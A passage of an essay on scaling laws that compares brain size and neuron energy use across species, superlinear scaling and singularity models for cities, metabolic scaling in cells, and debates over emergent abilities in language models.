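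*Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others* (Deaner et al., 2006) pooled published experiments on nonhuman primates, covering nine kinds of test, and found that some genera outperformed others across these tests. In 2007 the same group compared eight measures of brain size with these results. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, total brain size and neocortex size were both good predictors, while measures that controlled for body size were not. Robert Deaner cautioned that they had too few species to be conclusive, and that some correction for body size is probably needed, since it is hard to believe that elephants and whales are smarter than people.

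Later primate studies mostly support this. Van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, found that short-term memory evolved together with total brain size across 41 species. As a compromise on body size, *A farewell to EQ* proposes subtracting only the brain tissue that a bigger body needs. Comparing males with females of the same species gives a scaling exponent of about 0.27 for that tissue, far below the exponent across all mammals.

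In the largest experiment, which included more than primates, MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two self-control tasks in 2014. In one task, the animal had to reach food inside a transparent cylinder through an open end instead of bumping into the front. The best performers were mainly the species with the largest brains in absolute terms.

But the result doesn't extend well beyond monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates* notes that in MacLean's data, the correlation with brain size is significant for that group (p < 0.01) but not for other mammals (p = 0.71). *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports ape-level scores from birds with far smaller brains. Cats matched apes too, and *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* attributes differences in performance to the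 size of the apparatus, a plastic tube. If tube size can change how species rank, the cylinder task is an unreliable measure of intelligence.

Even a perfect correlation would not give a scaling exponent. These tests produce rankings or percentages of correct answers, and there is no unit of intelligence that would let us say a gorilla is twice as intelligent as a lemur. Suppose ability is proportional to the number of neurons on one scale. Squaring every score keeps the animals in the same order but changes the exponent from 1 to 2, and taking square roots changes it to 1/2. The finding that animals with more neurons tend to do better is therefore compatible with rising, constant or falling returns. AI researchers do have a defined quantity to measure, the loss, although a lower loss isn't the same as more intelligence.

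### Six kilocalories per billion neurons

Energy does have a unit. Herculano-Houzel combined published measurements of the brain's glucose use with neuron counts for six species:

| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons | Glucose per neuron (mouse = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.42 | 71 million | 1.00 |
| Rat | 1.8 | 200 million | 1.17 |
| Squirrel | 5.5 | 472 million | 1.36 |
| Macaque | 87 | 6.4 billion | 0.95 |
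| Baboon | 149 | 10.9 billion | 1.15 |
| Human | 1,509 | 86 billion | 1.05 |

Among the species measured, the number of neurons varies 1,200-fold, but the energy used per neuron varies only 1.4-fold. The brain's total energy use therefore rises almost in proportion to its number of neurons, with an exponent of 0.988, at about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. A human brain uses about 516 kilocalories a day. It accounts for 20% of the body's energy use but 2% of its mass because it contains so many neurons, each of which uses no more energy than a mouse's.

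Larger brains use less energy per gram. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that the brain's energy use rises as its volume to the power 0.86. At about that exponent, a brain 100 times larger uses 50 times the energy, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*. That is a smaller reduction per gram than Kleiber's law gives for whole bodies. Energy use per neuron barely falls, since 100 times as many neurons would use about 95 times the energy. A gram of a large brain uses less energy mainly because it tends to contain fewer neurons.

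Six species is a small sample, and among the three rodents, energy use per neuron rises steadily from mouse to squirrel. The rate of 6 kilocalories also depends on where the neurons are. A cortical neuron uses at least ten times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, so the average stays steady across species only if the ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons stays roughly the same. The rate should not apply to elephants, which have a different ratio.

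A neural network's computation per token also grows in proportion to its size, but this similarity is only in the resources the extra parts use, not in how much they improve performance.

Simões, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality*, argue that brains do have an economy of scale in how often neurons fire. They estimate that total firing in the cortex rises as the number of neurons to the power 0.76 in rodents and 0.86 in primates, so the average neuron fires less often in a larger brain. They cite rates of about 4.3 times a second in rats and 1.15 in humans. This is compatible with each neuron using the same amount of energy in a larger brain, because each signal takes more energy in human cortical neurons, which have longer branches and more connections.

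Their explanation of the exponents is less convincing. They modelled activity as avalanches, in which one neuron's firing sets off others, in networks tuned to produce avalanches of many sizes. In these models, and in two standard models of collapsing sandpiles, activity grew with an exponent between 0.37 and 0.60. This growth is sublinear, as in mammals, but the exponents are well below the mammalian values, so the claim that they "align with experimental observations" is too strong. The mammalian values are also indirect, because Simões and colleagues infer a decline in firing per neuron from the decline in glucose use per unit of brain volume that Karbowski measured. Herculano-Houzel explains the same decline in glucose use by the lower density of neurons in larger brains. Direct recordings of firing rates in more than two species would help to settle which explanation is right.

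### Did hominids get rising returns?

If every neuron uses a fixed amount of energy, larger hominid brains needed more energy. In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that this energy came from a reduction in the size of the gut, another organ that uses a lot of energy. Ana Navarrete and colleagues looked for this trade-off across mammals in 2011 and found no tendency for larger-brained species to have smaller guts. That is strong evidence against a general rule, though the trade-off could still have happened once, in hominids.

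Hominids could also have taken in more energy. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain, with about 30 billion neurons, needs 180 kilocalories a day, so doubling the neurons would take another 180. Orangutans already spend four to five hours a day feeding, and when fruit is scarce they eat about 1,800 kilocalories a day at best and lose weight. In 2012, Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel generalized this argument, proposing that an ape's limited feeding time forces a tradeoff between body size and number of neurons. Cooking would have relaxed this limit, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat.

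Evolution doesn't keep enlarging an organ that uses a lot of energy unless the enlargement leads to more offspring. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, therefore took the growth of hominid brains as evidence that the marginal fitness returns to intelligence were rising. He was careful not to treat it as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size. That is a much better use of the fossils than Sutskever's. The faster growth that Püschel and colleagues found in later species also gives Yudkowsky's argument some support.

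The best objection to treating skull growth as evidence of rising returns is that skulls would also have grown if neurons had become easier to supply with energy. Suppose the fitness benefit of N neurons is k·log N, so that each extra neuron helps less than the last, and that the energy each neuron uses reduces fitness by c. Selection favours growth until the marginal benefit, k/N, has fallen to c, which happens at N = k/c. If cooking halves c, the favoured number of neurons doubles, even though returns are still diminishing. Rising returns would mean that k grew, perhaps because language made each neuron more useful. We can estimate N roughly from skulls, but not whether it grew because k rose or because c fell.

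If larger brains helped mainly in outwitting neighbours, a small advantage could also have led to many more offspring without adding much to what anyone could do. Selection did not always favour larger brains either, and *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. A weaker version of Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds, which is that increases in brain size kept bringing returns all the way from an ape's brain to ours.

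### Why would more neurons help?

Differences between people make scaling look less convincing. Human brains differ in size by less than a factor of two, but people differ enormously in abilities such as mathematics. If brains followed the Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.34, then 20% more neurons would reduce the reducible error by only 6%, so such a power law across species would predict that people have almost equal ability.

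Large differences in ability between people don't refute a power law across species. A small reduction in error may make many more problems solvable, and we may notice only the tasks on which people differ, ignoring the many that everyone or no one can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the strongest reply is that comparing people doesn't isolate the effect of brain size. Brain size hardly changes among people, while genes, health, interests and education all vary. It has a modest positive correlation with IQ, about what one would expect if size matters and other things matter more. Comparing species averages removes much of this variation. The differences between people do show how much ability can change at nearly the same brain size, which looks more like a change in the power law's coefficient.

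Astral Codex Ten asks why extra neurons should help with puzzles like those in IQ tests, which give you a minute to spot a pattern. Extra storage doesn't seem to explain it, because someone who has practised on thousands of these puzzles has more patterns stored than a genius who hasn't, and still does worse. The blog's guess is that concepts overlap more when there are fewer neurons (superposition), which makes it harder to find a solution before losing track of the problem.

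A friend of Astral Codex Ten's author gives a more general answer, probably the best available. A larger network can represent a richer set of functions, and if it has more parts than the minimum needed, many different arrangements come close to the right answer, so learning is more likely to find one of them. This explains why more neurons should help but not by how much, so it gives no exponent. For artificial networks, Liu and Gore's version of the superposition argument gives an exponent for width, which can be checked by training models of different widths. In people, it is uncertain even whether more neurons go with higher intelligence. The blog's author knows of nobody who has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, perhaps because counting neurons requires dissolving the brain.

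## Does growth in size bring new behaviour in cities, organisms and language models?

Unlike studies of brains, which give no exponent for the returns to size, studies of cities give dozens, some of them above 1. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) compared cities within the United States, China and Europe. The team included Geoffrey West, the physicist behind the WBE theory. They treated a city as a single labour market, meaning an urban core plus the areas from which many people commute to it.

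A city's infrastructure grows more slowly than its population, with scaling exponents near 0.8. Things that each person or household needs, such as homes, grow in proportion to population. Wages, patents and crime grow faster than population.

| Measure | Cities | Exponent | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations, US | 318 | 0.77 | −15% |
| Road surface, Germany | 29 | 0.83 | −11% |
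| Electrical cable length, Germany | 380 | 0.87 | −9% |
| Homes, US | 316 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Total wages, US | 361 | 1.12 | +9% |
| Serious crimes, US | 287 | 1.16 | +12% |
| New patents, US | 331 | 1.27 | +21% |

For the third group, an exponent of 1.15 means that a city with twice the population has 2^1.15, or about 2.2, times the output, which is 11% more per person. People often give the increase per person as 15%, mistaking the exponent for a percentage.

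The usual explanation is that people in large cities share infrastructure and have more contact. But *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), a review, reports no consensus on the mechanism. Bettencourt's model explains the infrastructure exponents with branching networks like those in the WBE theory.

### Infinite growth in finite time

Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that cities are, on average, scaled versions of one another. If so, a small city's behaviour and the scaling exponents are enough to predict everything a large city does. Their more dramatic claim comes from an equation for how cities grow.

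Suppose a city of N people produces resources Y₀·N^β per year. It needs R per year to maintain each resident and E to add a new one. Whatever is left after maintenance goes into growth, so:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

If β is below 1, maintenance eventually equals output, and growth stops at a population of (Y₀/R)^(1/(1−β)). Animals also stop growing at a certain size, and the same equation fits their growth well. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, a city that starts above a minimum size of (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1)) grows faster and faster, because its output exceeds maintenance by more as it grows.

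If we ignore maintenance, the percentage growth rate is proportional to N^(β−1). With β = 1.15, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 50 years, the second takes 45 and the third about 41. The infinite series of doublings adds up to roughly 500 years, so the population becomes infinite at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

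No real city reaches the singularity, because resources run out first, and the model then predicts stagnation and collapse. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a major innovation can prevent this by changing the equation's parameters and starting a new cycle of growth. But the time until the next singularity is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the start of the cycle, so a city ten times larger has about 29% less time. Innovations must therefore come ever faster, at intervals of a few decades or less for a large city. As evidence, they cite successive bursts in New York's population growth and, for waves of technological change, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

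West still holds this view. In Peter Hinssen's interview with him, *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies* (March 2026), West says that people may be at or near the limit of how quickly they can adapt, and that the data point towards a singularity. He does not apply the theory to AI models there. The passage on AI, about a company of thirty people running 270 AI agents, is Hinssen's own.

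The growth equation predicts that if β is above 1, large cities will grow by a higher percentage than small ones in the same country. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, using US census data from 1850 to 2020 and worldwide satellite data from 1975 to 2025. Large cities grow fastest early in a country's urbanisation, but later, cities of all sizes grow at similar rates, as the equation predicts for β = 1. This is strong evidence against using the equation to forecast the growth of cities in rich countries.

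### How far above 1 is the exponent?

The exponents are also in dispute. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, refitted the economic output of 366 US metropolitan areas and got an exponent of 1.12, in line with the original work. Population accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of total output, but it would account for 94% even if output per person were unrelated to city size, because larger populations produce more in total. For output per person, the figure is only 24%.

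Kleiber's law is much less vulnerable to this objection. With a 3/4 exponent, energy use per gram falls about eightfold from the smallest to the largest of Kleiber's 13 species. With an exponent of 1.12, a city with a hundred times the population would have only 1.7 times the output per person, while output per person in Shalizi's data varies by a factor of 5.2.

Shalizi also tried other curves. One in which output per person levels off in large cities fitted slightly better than the power law, though not by enough to really tell them apart. If output per person does level off, growth is at most exponential and never reaches a singularity. Shalizi calls extrapolations to a singularity "speculative at best".

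To test the cause, Shalizi finally added the output shares of four industries, including finance and information technology, for the 133 cities with complete data. Population then had no detectable effect on output per person. His explanation is that specialists need many customers, so they settle in central places that serve a whole region or country. In *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013), Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn call this type of analysis redundant because a city's mix of industries itself follows from its size. That is a fair point, since holding constant something that size causes would hide part of the effect of size. But Shalizi finds it implausible that adding people to a city would automatically change its industries. Their argument also doesn't settle whether output per person levels off.

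In *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (2010), Bettencourt's group had already defended the use of totals, arguing that figures per person mix the general effect of size with each city's own strengths and weaknesses. This is a good reason not to rank cities by those figures, but it doesn't make size a better predictor of output per person.

Another problem is deciding where a city ends. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways by varying the required population density, the share of commuters and the minimum size. Most measures grew in proportion to population however they drew the boundaries, including total income, which should have grown faster than population. For patents, the exponent was above 1 when they included all cities above 10,000 people, but the data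 were compatible with 1 when they included only those above 50,000. Some cities of more than 180,000 people had no patents in ten years, while Cambridge had far more than its size would suggest. Arcaute and colleagues think London's dominance may make England and Wales unusual, so their result doesn't refute the US exponents, but it does count against a universal law.

The choice of city boundary can also affect sublinear exponents. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, a 2026 study of the United States, reports that including cities' thinly populated fringes often moves these exponents towards 1.

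The estimated exponent also depends on the statistical method. The standard fit assumes that, on logarithmic axes, cities scatter equally around the line at every size. In *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016) tried five models of the scatter on 15 datasets. For the number of theatres in European cities, the exponent ranged from 0.91 to 1.47 depending on the model. But in all five models, US economic output stayed superlinear, at 1.11 to 1.14, and US roads stayed sublinear, at 0.81 to 0.85. The best-known American results are therefore fairly robust as descriptions, even if the same pattern doesn't appear everywhere.

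### Following one city

The growth equation applies an exponent measured across many cities to a single city over time. *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2017) tested this step with traffic delays in 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014. Pooling all cities and years gave an exponent of 1.36. Only about 30% of the cities followed a single power law over time, and their average exponent was 2.46. In another 40%, the trend changed abruptly. In Akron, delay per driver rose and then stayed flat, and in Albuquerque it eventually fell as the number of drivers grew. Two cities of the same size can therefore have different delays, depending on their histories.

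*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) reports an even larger gap for wages. Across 363 US metropolitan areas, the exponent was 1.13 in 2006 and changed very little from 1969 to 2015. For individual cities over time, the exponent averaged between 4 and 5.

Bettencourt and colleagues had offered an explanation for such gaps in 2020, which Marquis and Barthelemy describe and dispute. If the coefficient Y₀ grows at a rate η and a city's population grows at a rate γ, the exponent for that city over time is roughly:

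single-city exponent ≈ cross-city exponent + η/γ

Suppose national economic growth raises wages by 3% a year everywhere, while one city's population grows by 1% a year. The exponent measured by following that city over time is then 4.13, compared with 1.13 across cities, although the effect of size is the same. Marquis and Barthelemy object that the formula behind this calculation gives arbitrarily large exponents for cities that barely grow, and that the two exponents agree only under very restrictive conditions.

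Bettencourt and colleagues better explain the large exponents for wages, because wages also rise in cities that aren't growing. But removing the national trend does not always bring the exponent for individual cities over time closer to the cross-city exponent. In a study of more than 5,000 Brazilian cities, it did so in some cases for economic output but not for the length of water networks. Built-up land is harder for Bettencourt and colleagues to explain. Its exponent was 0.5 to 0.7 across 19 cities, but within each city, land grew roughly in proportion to population. Nobody has shown that a city that doubles in size will move along the cross-city line.

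AI researchers face the same problem when a company's successive models differ in method as well as compute.

### A change of exponent as a sign of new organisation

A power law with a single exponent describes systems that stay alike as they grow. A change of exponent might therefore show where their organisation changes. Sutskever's reading of the hominid brain slope depends on this idea, and biology seemed to have a much better example in the energy use of bacteria, single-celled eukaryotes and animals. (Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus.)

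In 2010, John DeLong and colleagues reported in *Shifts in metabolic scaling, production, and efficiency across major evolutionary transitions* that metabolic rate rises superlinearly with body mass in bacteria and their relatives, linearly in single-celled eukaryotes, and sublinearly in animals. They proposed that each major change in metabolic design removed an old constraint and introduced a new one. The WBE theory makes this plausible because it derives the 3/4 exponent from branching supply networks such as blood vessels, which single cells lack.

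But Marshall, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and Consequences of Size Declines in Unicells*, have overturned the result, with DeLong as a co-author. Small cells use so little oxygen that researchers put many more of them in the measuring chamber. Crowded cells use less energy each, so small cells looked more frugal than they are, which made the slope too steep. Marshall and colleagues allowed for this with a term for density D:

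metabolic rate per cell ∝ M^β × D^γ

Across 307 measurements from about 240 species, the estimated exponent β was 0.793 (95% confidence interval 0.701 to 0.885), close to the usual figures for animals. Neither the exponent nor the coefficient differed detectably between bacteria and single-celled eukaryotes.

Crowding may not explain the whole error. If density is inversely proportional to cell mass, ignoring it raises the exponent by the size of γ, which Marshall and colleagues put at about 0.16. That would raise the exponent from 0.79 to 0.95, close to the old value for single-celled eukaryotes but well below the superlinear values for bacteria, one of which was 1.97. Studies within single species suggest that density has a much stronger effect, around 0.8, which would give an exponent of about 1.6. Poor data on cell size may also have contributed. *Life's Energy and Information* points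 out that the sizes of the bacteria in the earlier data came from different sources than their metabolic rates.

The correction weakens the case for treating exponents as signs of organisation. Eukaryotic cells have a nucleus and usually mitochondria, which release most of their energy, while bacteria have neither. Although this is one of the largest differences in organisation among living things, it did not visibly change the exponent. New organisation can therefore appear without a break in scaling, and a change in measurement alone can produce an apparent break.

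### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

In AI writing, "emergence" often just means a sudden gain in ability with scale. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

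Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps turn into steady improvement under a smoother measure of success. The addition figures show how this can happen. Suppose an answer has three digits, the model must get all of them right, and its errors on different digits are independent. The accuracy per digit is then the cube root of the accuracy for whole answers:

| Parameters | Whole answers correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
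|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The last step covers nearly four doublings in size, and the first only about one. Accuracy on whole answers rises by 6 percentage points per doubling in the first step and 19 in the second, so progress seems to speed up. Accuracy per digit rises by 19 points per doubling and then 13, so progress seems to slow down.

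This is a good reply to the claim that the jump was unpredictable, at least for tasks where one can measure partial success. The jump still matters, because someone adding up a bill needs the whole answer to be right. Other researchers doubt that smoother measures remove every jump. Another explanation for the jumps is that larger models are better at learning from examples in the prompt and following instructions, which would improve their scores on many tests at once.

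### Looking inside the network

Krakauer and colleagues think a sudden gain is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. In complexity science, emergence means that a system's parts have organised themselves in a way that allows a new, shorter description that is good enough to predict what the system does next. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density, without tracking each molecule.

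Krakauer and colleagues use allometric scaling as the baseline for judging emergence. As long as one exponent holds, a system grows without new kinds of behaviour. The scaling breaks when different sizes need different exponents. A break is evidence of emergence if a new internal structure appears with it and explains the improved performance. A jump in test scores alone is weak evidence, because a program can also start working suddenly when a programmer adds the last missing line.

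Krakauer and colleagues found only a few studies that might pass their test for emergence. The most persuasive, by Guth and Ménard, was still in preparation in 2025. It concerns double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises, then falls again as the network grows. Double descent is not enough to show emergence, since simple regression can produce it too. But in a convolutional network, a type mostly used for images, the peak in the error coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the network's weights, from exponential to scale-free. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability. For language models, they cite a study in which a sharp fall in the loss coincided with the appearance of an internal structure for syntax.

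A better-known case is OthelloGPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, although its training data contained only lists of moves. The study did not vary the network's size, so it can't show a break in scaling. A later analysis described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves.

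They therefore judged the evidence for emergence in language models incomplete. They set a higher standard for emergent intelligence, which would require a model to solve many kinds of problem efficiently with a few reusable concepts, as physicists do when they apply the inverse-square law to both gravity and sound. Higher test scores since 2025 don't settle whether models meet this standard, because it concerns how a model reaches its answers.

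The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 doesn't yet pass the test either, because it may not involve a new exponent, and OpenAI did not identify a new structure inside the models. Even a confirmed change of exponent would not establish new organisation, since in Liu and Gore's theory softmax can steepen the loss curve without it. Evidence from inside the network therefore matters most. The most direct check would be to remove the new structure and see whether the ability disappears.
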